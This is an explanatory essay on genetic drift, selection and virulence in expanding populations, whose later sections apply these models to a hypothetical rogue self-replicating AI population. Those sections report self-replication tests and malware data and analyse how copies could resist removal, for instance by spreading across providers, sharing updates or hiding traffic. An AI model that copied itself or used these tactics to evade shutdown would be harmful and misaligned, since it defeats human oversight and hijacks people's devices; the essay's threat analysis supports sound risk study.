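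A sector disappears from the edge when the boundaries on either side of it meet. Its cells stay behind in the colony and can no longer take part in the expansion. The 92 boundaries measured in 12 colonies wandered sideways faster than an ordinary random walk would, which makes them meet more often. But the colony's growing circumference pulls the boundaries apart. Eventually they stop meeting, and the remaining sectors stay at the edge for as long as the colony expands.

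The number of surviving sectors should therefore depend more on the size of the original drop than on the number of cells in it. By the paper's scaling argument, doubling the drop's radius would leave about 27% more sectors. Yeast colonies, whose sector boundaries were straighter, kept many more sectors than bacterial colonies did.

Another colony started with about 1,000 cells, only 5% of them from one strain. Two lines from that minority still grew into sectors that reached the edge. These cells had no advantage, but gained permanent places at the front because of where they were early on.

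The experiment doesn't show how large an advantage a latecomer would need to overcome this effect, because neither strain had an advantage. *Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions* studies chance and advantage together in four strains of *E. coli*. The pattern also depends on the cells being unable to move and on growth across a flat surface. If individuals could jump ahead of the front or mix behind it, a position at the edge would matter less. García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024), in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, grew two strains inside a gel and noted that few experiments had studied expansion in three dimensions.

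### B.1.177

A variant can also become common in a human epidemic because of where it happens to be, as the coronavirus lineage B.1.177 did. *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe* (Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues, 2021) traced this lineage through virus genomes from across the continent. The earliest reliable samples, seven from Spain and one from the Netherlands, date from June 20, 2020. The lineage seems to have spread first among farm workers in northeastern Spain. Within a month it made up about half of Spanish samples, and by September or October it had reached 15% to 80% in many other countries.

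Laboratory tests gave little evidence of the large advantage that such a fast rise suggests. The lineage's mutation in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, did not noticeably change how antibodies bound to the protein. Harmless test viruses with the mutation infected cells about 1.3 times as well as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Travel was another possible explanation. Many European countries reopened their borders on June 15, and holiday travel peaked in July and August. Over roughly the same period, weekly cases in Spain rose from about 10 to 100 per 100,000 people, while most of Europe had few cases. Returning travelers could therefore account for a large share of infections in their home countries.

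To test this explanation, Hodcroft and colleagues built a model in which every lineage grew at the same rate within a country, but only B.1.177 received new cases from Spain. They estimated travel from mobile-phone roaming data and infection risk from case rates in the provinces people visited. The model implied about 380 introductions into the United Kingdom over the summer, 320 into Germany and 90 into Switzerland. It reproduced the timing in many countries, where the lineage's share rose in July and August and then leveled off.

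However, the model predicted that imports would account for 2% to 12% of cases after the summer, and the observed shares were up to 11 times as high as predicted. A real advantage could explain the gap, but so could undercounting of infected travelers. German authorities recorded 982 infections probably from Spain during a period for which the model predicted 452. In Switzerland, people infected in Spain had a median age of 30, compared with 35 for those infected at home, and younger people tend to have more contacts. That might explain why newly introduced B.1.177 lines grew slightly faster for a short time. The researchers concluded that travel and local conditions explained most of the spread, but they could not rule out a slight advantage.

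*SARS-CoV-2 European resurgence foretold*, a separate analysis of genomes and travel, found that introduced lineages led to comparatively little onward spread in countries that already had many cases, such as Belgium and France. The logistic example shows the same effect, since a variant that arrives in a small population gets a larger share than one that arrives in a large population. But B.1.177 was introduced hundreds of times in each of several countries, so it needed much less luck than a single new copy would.

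In early 2021, the lineage B.1.1.7 replaced B.1.177 in most of Europe. B.1.1.7 had spread across Europe in late 2020, when most countries had many infections and travel alone could not explain a rapid rise. Hodcroft and colleagues took this as evidence that B.1.1.7 had a real transmission advantage.

### Competition among established variants

An established variant is unlikely to be lost by chance, but a more advantageous one can still replace it. Without *recombination*, the mixing of inherited differences from separate lines, two variants that arise in different individuals can never end up in the same one. If one line takes over completely, the others disappear, however well established they were.

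How often this happens depends on how quickly variants arrive. Desai and Fisher compare the time between establishments with the time an established variant needs to become common. Variants take over one after another if NU is much smaller than 1/ln(Ns). In a population of 10,000 with s = 0.01, 1/ln(Ns) is about 0.2. With U = 0.0001, NU is 1, so variants overlap. One establishes every 50 generations, and each needs about 460 to become common, so around nine more establish in the meantime.

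An early variant can lose to a stronger one that arises later among individuals with the common version, which Desai and Fisher call *clonal interference*. Suppose the variant that arose at 100 individuals has a 12% share when the population is nearly full, and a rival with s = 0.03 then appears and survives. The rival starts with the equivalent of 17 copies, against about 1,170 of the early variant. The ratio between them shifts in the rival's favor by 2% per generation, so the rival overtakes after about 210 generations. The early variant peaks at 36% of the population and falls to 0.3% by 500 generations after the rival appears.

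A head start protects an early variant much better against a rival whose advantage is only slightly larger. A rival with s = 0.011 would need more than 3,000 generations to catch up, and one with the same advantage as the early variant would catch up only by luck. As the early variant becomes common, it also raises the average growth rate that newcomers have to beat. A new variant of equal strength that arises in the old common version then has no advantage over most of the population.

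Carriers of the early variant can also acquire further advantages. A line with two variants of equal strength outgrows any line with only one, and a larger line has more copies in which the second variant can arise, so an early start can make further gains more likely. But at a 12% share, carriers produce only about 12% of new variants, and a sufficiently strong one may well arise elsewhere first. If the winning variant arises in a carrier, the early variant spreads with it, even though most of the early variant's original copies leave no lasting descendants.

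In large populations, many lines accumulate several variants at once. Desai and Fisher give a rough formula for the average rate at which a population's growth advantage then increases, assuming that all variants are equally strong and the population size is constant:

rate ≈ 2s² × ln(Ns) / (ln(s/U))²

In the model, one variant takes over about every 260 generations in a population of one million with s = 0.01 and U = 0.00001. If every variant that escaped chance loss went on to fix, one would do so every 10 generations. The great majority of variants that escape chance loss therefore still lose to competitors. A tenfold larger population would adapt only about 25% faster, because most of the additional variants would arise in lines that are already being outcompeted.

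Otto and Whitlock also warn that the flux, N × U × P, overestimates how many variants will fix when NU is large, because variants interfere with one another's spread. The reduction is modest if recombination is frequent. For an expansion without recombination, the 5,000U in the first example counts the variants that escape early chance loss, but far fewer may still have descendants after the competition. Whether an early variant is among them depends on how much stronger its later rivals are.

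## When a variant's advantage depends on whether the population is growing

An early variant can fall behind even if no stronger rival arises, because its advantage may shrink when conditions change. Most of the calculations so far held the selection coefficient s constant, but s is the difference between two growth rates. If a variant changes its carriers' copying or removal rate by a fixed percentage, s depends on how high that rate is at the time.

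Suppose the common version copies itself at rate b and disappears at rate d per day. A variant that copies itself 10% faster has an advantage of 0.1 × b, and one that copies at the normal speed but disappears half as fast has an advantage of 0.5 × d.

| Conditions | b | d | Fast copier's advantage | Persistent variant's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Full environment | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
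| Takedown | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The fast copier outgrows the persistent variant only while b is more than five times d. Over 50 days of expansion, the ratio of fast copiers to persistent ones rises by 65%, but about two days of takedown cancel that gain. The persistent variant also shrinks during the takedown, losing about 21% of its copies per day, compared with 38% for the common version.

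These figures assume that crowding slows copying. If crowding increases removal instead, b and d are both 0.20 in a full environment, and the fast copier keeps its advantage of 0.02. The figures also assume that the persistent variant's trait helps it survive the takedown. If the trait halves only the ordinary losses of 0.02, and the takedown adds 0.48 to every version's removal rate, the variant's advantage stays at 0.01.

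### Growth rate and lifetime transmission

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in diseases. They usually assume a trade-off in which strains that spread faster also kill their hosts sooner, which ends the infection. In this theory, *virulence* means how much an infection raises its host's death rate.

Suppose that when every host is susceptible, an infection with a mild strain causes 0.3 new infections per day and lasts ten days on average. An infection with a virulent strain causes 0.5 per day but lasts only four days on average. A mild infection therefore causes three new infections in total and a virulent one causes two, but the virulent strain still grows faster at first because its new infections come sooner.

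| Hosts still susceptible | Mild strain's growth per day | Virulent strain's growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | −0.083 |

Once a quarter of the hosts are no longer susceptible, the mild strain grows faster than the virulent one. The mild strain can keep spreading until only a third of the hosts are still susceptible, and by then the virulent strain is shrinking.

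Day and Proulx (2004), in *A General Theory for the Evolutionary Dynamics of Virulence*, give an equation for this effect. Let v be the average virulence, h the density of susceptible hosts, β the rate of transmission per susceptible host, and q the amount of variation in virulence among strains. In their simplest case,

dv/dt = q × (h × dβ/dv − 1)

The first term in the brackets is the benefit of extra virulence, which is proportional to the number of hosts available. The second is the loss to the pathogen from killing its host, which doesn't depend on h. Virulence should therefore rise early in an epidemic and fall as susceptible hosts run out, as Lenski and May predicted in 1994. How far it rises depends on q, because with little variation the epidemic ends before the mix of strains has changed much.

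In this model, the way infections end also affects which strains do well. If hosts recover faster and can catch the disease again, the number of susceptible hosts rises immediately, which favors virulence. A higher death rate from other causes among all hosts reduces that number at first, which favors milder strains. In the long run, however, the higher death rate favors virulence too, because a strain gains less by sparing a host that will soon die anyway. So heavy removal that no strain can avoid doesn't necessarily favor persistence.

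Even if two strains cause the same number of infections, a difference in timing can give one the advantage in a growing epidemic and the other the advantage in a shrinking one. Suppose each infection causes two more, after four days in one strain and after eight in the other. The early strain grows at a rate of 0.17 per day and the late one at 0.09. If each infection instead causes half an infection on average, the rates are −0.17 and −0.09, so the late strain declines more slowly and its share of infections rises. Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022), in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*, found this pattern for more realistic distributions of infection times. When a variant's epidemic is neither growing nor shrinking, its timing makes no difference.

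### Competition between two forms of a virus

Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested the predicted reversal with phage λ, a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus can burst a cell and release new virus particles, or it can insert its genes into the cell's chromosome and multiply whenever the cell divides. A cell carrying the inserted virus is immune to further infection by the virus. The normal virus relies mostly on insertion, while a mutant with a single genetic change bursts cells much more often.

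The researchers let the two forms compete in eight small vessels with a steady flow of fresh food. At the start, the two forms were equally common among infected cells. Only about 1% of the cells were infected in four of the vessels, and nearly all were infected in the other four. Each form carried a fluorescent marker, and the researchers swapped the colors between replicates to check that the markers weren't causing the result.

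In the vessels that started with 1% of cells infected, the virus infected nearly all the cells within about ten hours. The virulent mutant quickly outnumbered the normal virus and kept its advantage for the first seven hours, then began to decline. In the vessels that started with nearly every cell infected, the mutant's share of the virus fell from the start. In a second experiment, with six vessels started at 1%, 10% or 99% infected, the mutant's peak was lower when more cells were infected at the start.

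Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later fitted a more detailed model to the data from the first experiment. The virulent mutant inserted itself into only about 3% of the cells it infected, compared with 35% for the normal virus. Once inserted, it reactivated and burst the cell at about 1.2% per hour, compared with 0.26%. When no susceptible cells remain, the ratio of mutant to normal virus falls by the difference between these rates, 0.93% per hour. The ratio takes about 75 hours to halve, so the decline was much slower than the initial rise.

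In the refit, the virulent mutant lost even though it had the higher lifetime transmission by the standard measure. Benhamou and colleagues estimated that one infection causes 2.20 new ones for the mutant and 1.48 for the normal virus when all other cells are susceptible. When susceptible cells are scarce, the normal virus does better because it can multiply inside dividing cells without infecting new ones. More generally, the long-run winner in such models is the strain that can persist with the fewest susceptible hosts. In the simple example with two strains, that strain also had the higher lifetime transmission, but here it did not.

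These experiments are good evidence that selection can reverse during an epidemic. They don't measure establishment, because both forms started with far too many copies for chance to eliminate them. They also don't test transmission between neighbors, because the vessels were well mixed. According to *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, theory indicates that such transmission often favors less aggressive strains.

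Evidence from animal hosts is less clear. *Virulence evolution during a naturally occurring parasite outbreak* tracked a large outbreak that greatly reduced the host population. The researchers expected virulence to start high and then fall, but found no significant change in the parasite's effect on host lifespan or reproduction. The parasite did evolve to grow more slowly and produce fewer spores. In a 1997 experiment that Day and Proulx discuss, Ebert and Mangin regularly replaced infected water fleas with healthy ones. This should have favored virulence by supplying new hosts, but virulence fell. Ebert and Mangin suggested that infection by more than one strain was responsible, but Day and Proulx show that this explanation needs further conditions, such as infected hosts being easier to infect than healthy ones.

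### Establishment under a temporary advantage

A variant can establish while conditions favor it and decline afterward. We can see this by stopping the integral in the general survival formula at a chosen date, which gives the chance that a line still exists then.

In a very large population of constant size, where individuals disappear at rate 1 per generation, a new variant might have an advantage of 0.05 for 100 generations and then a disadvantage of 0.05. Its chance of lasting the first 100 generations is 4.8%, the same as if the advantage were permanent. Lineages that last that long have about 3,100 copies on average, far more than the roughly 20 at which a variant with this advantage establishes. But only 2.5% of all lineages still exist after 200 generations, and about one in 3,000 after 300.

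The variant could avoid this by eliminating the common version before conditions change. By Desai and Fisher's estimate, fixation with s = 0.05 takes about 64 generations in a population of 100 but 433 in a population of one million. A favorable period of 100 generations could therefore be long enough for fixation in the small population but not in the large one.

A variant is more likely to establish if its advantage fades to zero than if it turns into a disadvantage. *A Mutation–Selection Model of Protein Evolution under Persistent Positive Selection* finds that a variant whose advantage decays exponentially is as likely to fix as one with a constant advantage of some intermediate size. In *Establishment of New Mutations in Changing Environments*, Peischl and Kirkpatrick (2012) also replace a changing advantage with a single effective value, an average that gives most weight to the generations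 just after the variant appears. The chance of establishment is about twice this value. A variant that arises at a good moment can therefore have a high chance of establishing even if its long-term prospects are poor.

Uecker and Hermisson studied a population of constant size in which a variant's advantage rises and falls regularly between zero and 0.02, averaging 0.01. As with cycles in population size, a variant's chance of establishment depended on when it appeared if the cycle was very slow, and only on the average advantage if the cycle was very fast. For intermediate cycles of roughly 60 to 6,000 generations, variants did best if they appeared somewhat before the advantage peaked, because they were still rare when the advantage was strongest.

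A variant may also persist after its advantage ends if one of its carriers gains another beneficial mutation. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models "specialist" mutations, which help only in some conditions. While a specialist line is common, one of its members may gain a mutation that helps in all conditions, and the specialist mutation then spreads with it. The line succeeds in the long run if its descendants keep improving faster than the rest of the population.

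A later mutation might similarly have rescued the virulent phage by reducing the disadvantage its virulence caused. Berngruber and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but their first experiment lasted at most 60 hours.

### If fast copying has no cost

The fast copier in the first example has a smaller advantage when copying slows, but it never does worse than the common version. It could do worse only if it were also removed faster. The next table shows the net advantage per day of a variant that copies itself 10% faster, for different effects on its removal rate, with the same b and d as before.

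| Effect on removal rate | Expansion | Full environment | Takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% higher | +0.010 | −0.008 | −0.248 |
| 10% higher | +0.018 | 0 | −0.048 |
| Unchanged | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| 50% lower | +0.030 | +0.012 | +0.252 |

If a variant's copying rate b and removal rate d are both 10% higher, its advantage is 0.1 × (b − d), a tenth of the population's growth rate r. Its share therefore rises when the population grows and falls when the population shrinks. If copying still rises by 10% but removal rises by more, the variant starts losing share while the population is still growing, and if removal rises by less, it loses share only once the population is shrinking.

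A variant with a 50% higher removal rate gains 0.010 per day during expansion and loses 0.008 per day in a full environment. When the population alternates between the two, the variant gains share on average only if expansion takes up more than 44% of the time. One day of takedown cancels the gain from about 25 days of expansion.

A variant that copies itself faster and disappears less often does better than the common version in all three conditions, so if it establishes during growth, it keeps its advantage afterward.

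How common such variants are depends on the replicator. In phage λ the trade-off follows from the life cycle, since a virus that bursts its cell can no longer be copied when that cell divides. For diseases, *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists evidence that transmission and virulence rise together, including studies of malaria in mice and HIV in people. But the review adds that the shape of this relationship is critical. If transmission keeps rising in proportion to virulence, simple models predict that the most virulent strain wins in the long run as well. An intermediate strain wins only if each further increase in virulence brings a smaller gain in transmission.

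Some changes help a variant in both growth and decline without altering its average timing. Blanquart and colleagues found that a strain with more varied infection times always beats one with the same average and less variation, because its early infections help during growth and its late ones during decline. They also estimated that the Alpha variant of the coronavirus caused about 54% more infections per case than earlier strains, and Delta about 140% more than Alpha, with little change in average timing for either. The lead of a variant that causes more infections per case grows more slowly when transmission is low, but the variant still does better than its predecessor when both are declining.

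## Births, deaths and inherited differences in a rogue AI population

Nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI population would grow, how quickly its copies would disappear or how often they would change. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has not yet seen a full rogue replicator. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers told AI systems to copy themselves, and from older malicious software that spread without AI. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks it is reasonable to consider AI models spreading on their own, but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

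### What counts as an individual

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training. An *agent* combines a model with written instructions (the *prompt*), software that lets the model use tools (the *harness*), and often stored notes.

A bacterium reproduces, dies and carries its inherited differences as a single cell, but an AI agent has no such natural unit. For example, one server may run a hundred instances of an agent from the same files. Counting instances gives a population of 100, even though switching off that one server would remove them all.

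Counting machines can also mislead, because one copy may need several machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The team ran a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 cheap Android TV boxes. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held two of its layers, and all 15 together made up one individual. It produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), or about 34,000 a day.

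N depends heavily on the choice of unit. Kimwolf, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet of similar size could run about 133,000 copies of a model. Their combined computing power would equal that of at most about 40 high-end graphics processors.

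A copy that needs many machines is also easier to lose. If each machine has a 1% chance of dropping out on a given day, a copy spread across 15 machines has a 14% chance of losing at least one. The copy then stops working unless it can move the missing layers to a spare machine.

The most useful definition of an individual for the formulas is the smallest set of files and machines that can make another complete copy of itself without help. The other quantities follow from this definition.

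| Quantity | Meaning for AI copies |
|---|---|
| Birth rate (b) | Complete working copies that one copy sets up per day |
| Death rate (d) | Rate per day at which a copy stops for good |
| Population size (N) | Complete working copies at a given moment |
| Carrying capacity (K) | Copies that the machines within reach can run |
| Variation rate (U) | Chance that a new copy carries a new inherited change that helps it spread |
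| Generation | Average time between a copy's start and the start of the copies it makes |

A new copy counts as a birth only when it can make copies itself. Tests often use a looser standard, counting a copy as successful if it answers a request. A copy that answers requests but can't reproduce adds to the number of running systems without starting a lineage.

Death means that a copy stops permanently. A copy that restarts after a power cut has not died.

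### Tests of self-copying

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two language models had made working copies of themselves under controlled conditions. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on the separate skills that a rogue system would need. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, used 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, taking weights out of a secured system, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

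That score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score just over 50%, so these results are compatible with a very low birth rate. The models also had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI cautions that even a model that can do every task might not complete the whole process.

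Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process of self-replication in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents had to get into a deliberately vulnerable machine, install a model and its harness there, and check that the copy worked. In some runs, the new copy then went on to the next machine. Over 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

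However, the researchers had the Anthropic and OpenAI models install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because commercial models like these have no access to their own weights, according to the website Live in the Future. Qwen is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights. A Qwen model that tried to copy its own weights succeeded 33% of the time. The same website gives a time of about 50 minutes per successful copy, which would be the generation time if each new copy immediately started making the next one.

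In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a 2026 prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs AI models on the processors of the computers it infects, so it does not depend on someone else's service. A lasting population would also need its own source of computing power unless it could keep using such a service.

Anthropic published its experiments on October 12, 2026. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. To test the full cycle, the team built a network of eight simulated Android devices without password protection and placed an agent on one. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

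GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the model, with 744 billion weights, was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. The agent spread but depended on one server for its reasoning, so the experiment demonstrated no births by the strict definition.

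Models that can complete the cycle are currently too large for cheap devices, and models that fit make too many mistakes when they combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying systems may be possible soon afterward. They expect a population of these systems to take days to double. Centrum.cz reports that just getting the model running on new hardware took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

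Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an "interesting technical paper" that hinted at "vendor exaggeration". In his view, running a small model on cheap TV boxes does not amount to a security crisis (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the team's own software launched the agents, that the team told them to spread and that the target machines had no protection (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). In Engadget's feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judges the threat less novel than it seems.

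Palisade's study drew similar objections. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly thought the results might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He said that sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine would be hard to miss, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

The critics are right that these tests can't be used to estimate a birth rate on the open internet. Anthropic's researchers also describe their network test as an upper bound on real-world success. The objections are weaker against the finding that models are improving quickly, which Palisade's 12-month comparison supports. But even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on schedule, that result will come from a test without security.

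### Growth and removal of older malware

Older malware provides rates measured on the real internet, though for programs far smaller than any useful language model. Mirai infected cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it spread to about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, at first doubling roughly every 75 minutes. It then leveled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, much as logistic growth predicts, and later peaked at about 600,000. K may not be fixed, since new versions of a program may infect new kinds of device.

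An AI population that doubled every four days would grow nearly 80 times more slowly than Mirai did at first. Growing from one copy to 133,000 would take about 17 doublings, or 68 days, if no copies disappeared and there was room for all of them.

Removal can be very slow. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied the cleanup of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onward. Six years after defenders took over the addresses it contacted for instructions, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the worm's makers had abandoned it. National cleanup programs had no visible effect, and infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

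Cheap connected devices may be just as hard to clean. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the owners of many such devices can't fix a flaw and have to replace the device.

Internet providers have removed infections much faster by quarantining customers. Among quarantined customers, 92% of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If infections disappear at a constant rate, those figures correspond to death rates of about 0.18 and 0.096 per day.

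The next table applies these rates to an AI population. The first column is the doubling time if no copy ever disappeared, and the survival chances come from the earlier formula 1 − d/b.

| Doubling time without removal | With d = 0.096 per day | With d = 0.18 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Doubles every 2.8 days; 72% of new lines survive | Doubles every 4.2 days; 48% survive |
| 4 days | Doubles every 9 days; 44% survive | Halves every 97 days; none survive |
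| 7 days | Doubles every 247 days; 3% survive | Halves every 8.5 days; none survive |

So a "doubling time of days" could mean rapid growth or certain extinction. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognizes such a population would keep growing only if its machines infected enough others.

Mirai's removal rates may not apply to AI agents. Mirai disappeared when a device restarted, which probably explains why so many infections ended without any notification. An AI agent that stored its files permanently could last longer. Defenders would also have to find the copies before they could quarantine them.

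By contrast, a copy that needs 15 boxes would last about 17 hours on average if each box disappeared at a rate of 0.096 per day and the copy could not replace it. That is less than the shortest time in Anthropic's tests for getting a model running on new hardware, so most such copies would disappear before they could reproduce. Such a population would need a reliable way to replace lost boxes.

The birth and death rates may also depend on each other. Copying a model involves moving several gigabytes of data, and machines that run one model together exchange unusual traffic. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between copying quickly and staying hidden. A variant that copied itself more often could also lose more copies to defenders, and once growth slowed, the extra births might not make up for the extra deaths.

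### What copies inherit

The variation rate U combines the chance that a new copy differs from its parent in a way it will pass on with the chance that the difference helps it spread. Copying errors supply much of the variation in genes, but they would supply almost none in an AI model's weights, because computers check files for errors as they transfer them. An agent could also detect even one wrong digit by calculating a short code from the original file and from the copy, then comparing the two codes. Any error that did get through would be unlikely to help the copy spread.

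Weights can still change if an agent retrains its model, or if it installs a smaller model because the new machine has too little memory. Prompts, stored notes and software settings are much easier to change. Palisade's agents passed on their prompts and harnesses along with the weights, so later copies could have inherited a changed prompt.

The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that rely on a commercial model and copy the instructions and other files that shape their behavior, but not the model's weights. One reader argues in the comments that such an agent could rewrite its prompt at will and switch to another model or harness almost as easily. It probably couldn't retrain its model to any useful degree, because it would depend on a company's model. Nearly all variation in such a population would come from text and software.

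In one of Anthropic's experiments, a nine-billion-parameter model left notes for later copies to inherit about how to get a model running on a new machine. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. If births rose in proportion, a copy with good notes would have 36% to 87% more offspring than one without notes. In a population of constant size where only a few copies had such notes, each of those copies' lines of descent would have a 26% to 46% chance of surviving.

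The experiment doesn't demonstrate natural selection, however. The model improved by learning from its own failures. If every line learns the same lessons at the same pace, b rises for the whole population and no line gains an advantage. Selection requires some lines to learn lessons that others miss, and to pass them on.

Notes and prompts may also be less stable than weights. Suppose a variant makes 10% more copies than the common version, but one copy in ten loses the useful change because an agent rewrites its notes. In a population of constant size, each carrier then leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 carriers on average, so the variant is certain to disappear. Exact copying makes new variants rare, but it also keeps useful ones from being lost in this way.

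The size of U determines whether any of this matters. In a constant population of 133,000 copies with a four-day generation time, where every advantageous variant copies itself 10% faster, each new one has about a 9% chance of establishing.

| Variation rate (U) | New variants per generation | Average time between establishments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.13 | 11 months |
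| 1 in a billion | 0.00013 | 900 years |

No experiment has measured U for AI agents. It could be near the last row's value in a population that copied only weights, and copied them exactly, and near or above the first row's value in one whose agents kept rewriting their own instructions.

### Hendrycks's argument and two objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI systems. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later individuals somewhat resemble earlier ones, and that some spread better than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet these conditions because many developers will build different systems, new systems will copy or imitate old ones, and companies will adopt whichever perform best. He fears that competition will favor AIs that act selfishly, for instance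 by deceiving people or gaining power over them.

Much of this argument concerns AIs that companies and armed forces choose to build. People supply the variation in those AIs and do much of the selecting. A rogue population would have to produce its own variation, unless criminals or other outsiders kept modifying it. Its environment would select for traits that helped copies find machines to run on and avoid removal.

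Selection in a rogue AI population could act on differences in notes, prompts and settings, which an agent may change as part of its ordinary work. It is less likely to act on differences in weights, because software can copy itself exactly, and selection has no effect among identical copies, however fiercely they compete.

Another objection is that an AI with goals would try to preserve them. A copy with different goals might compete with the original or work against it, so the original has a reason to check its copies, lock their files and shut down any that have changed. A population that did this well could keep U close to zero.

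But small models that often fail at a sequence of technical steps would probably also make mistakes when guarding against change. An agent can also improve its methods while keeping its goals. A copy that finds a quicker way to set itself up on new machines has a replication-favoring variant even if it has the same goals as its parent. An agent that strictly preserves its goals would prevent some changes, but it would have no reason to reject this one.

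Both objections are stronger against large changes in what AIs want than against small improvements in how they spread. Selection is possible under Hendrycks's conditions, but its speed would depend on U, the size of the advantages and the generation time. A variant with s = 0.01 needs 920 generations to become common among a million individuals. That would take 32 days at 50 minutes per generation, but ten years at four days per generation.

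### Changes that reach many copies at once

In biology, a new mutation almost always starts in a single individual. An AI agent could instead work out an improvement, test it and send it to other copies. The change would then skip the early stage, when carriers are few and most advantageous variants disappear.

Even if a single copy's line has only a 1% chance of surviving, sending the change to 500 copies whose lines survive or die out independently makes it almost certain that at least one line survives. Population growth would then hardly affect whether the change persists.

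An agent could also choose its changes intelligently instead of relying on random mutation, which rarely improves a working system. It can study why an attempt failed and try something else. Its judgment may still be wrong, and a mistake does more harm when the change is sent widely, because a faulty update could disable every copy that installed it, while a faulty mutation normally ends only one line.

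Copies could also exchange improvements. Like recombination, this would combine useful changes from separate lines in one agent, so established variants would compete less.

All of this requires copies to find one another and install what they receive. Zhou and Freeman think a population on scattered devices would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off. A single source of updates could become such a point, much as the addresses Conficker used gave defenders a way to cut it off from its makers. A copy that accepted changes too readily might also accept a harmful one from a defender.

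### Removal of many copies at once

Biological models usually treat deaths as separate events, apart from occasional culls. A rogue AI population might lose many copies at once whenever one company acted. TechRadar describes a type of replicator that would use stolen accounts to run on commercial AI services. If one provider blocked the accounts, every copy that relied on it would stop, however many there were. The agents in Anthropic's eight-device test had a similar weakness because they all relied on the server that ran GLM-5.2.

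When copies share a fate in this way, the survival formulas for independent lines overestimate a variant's chance of survival. Spreading across providers can then protect a variant better than making more copies with the same provider. If each provider has a 20% chance of removing all the copies it hosts in a given month, a variant with one provider has a 20% chance of disappearing, while a variant with three has a 0.8% chance if the providers act independently. If they share warnings and act together, the chance rises back toward 20%.

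Shared removal can also change which variants are common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies use one commercial provider, and the other 100 run their own weights on hijacked devices. If the provider blocks its 900, the population falls by 90%, and the self-hosted copies go from a tenth of the population to all of it, even if they copy themselves more slowly than the blocked copies did. Removing 90% of copies at random would instead leave about 90 provider-based copies and 10 self-hosted ones.

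## Does early expansion decide which AI variants take over?

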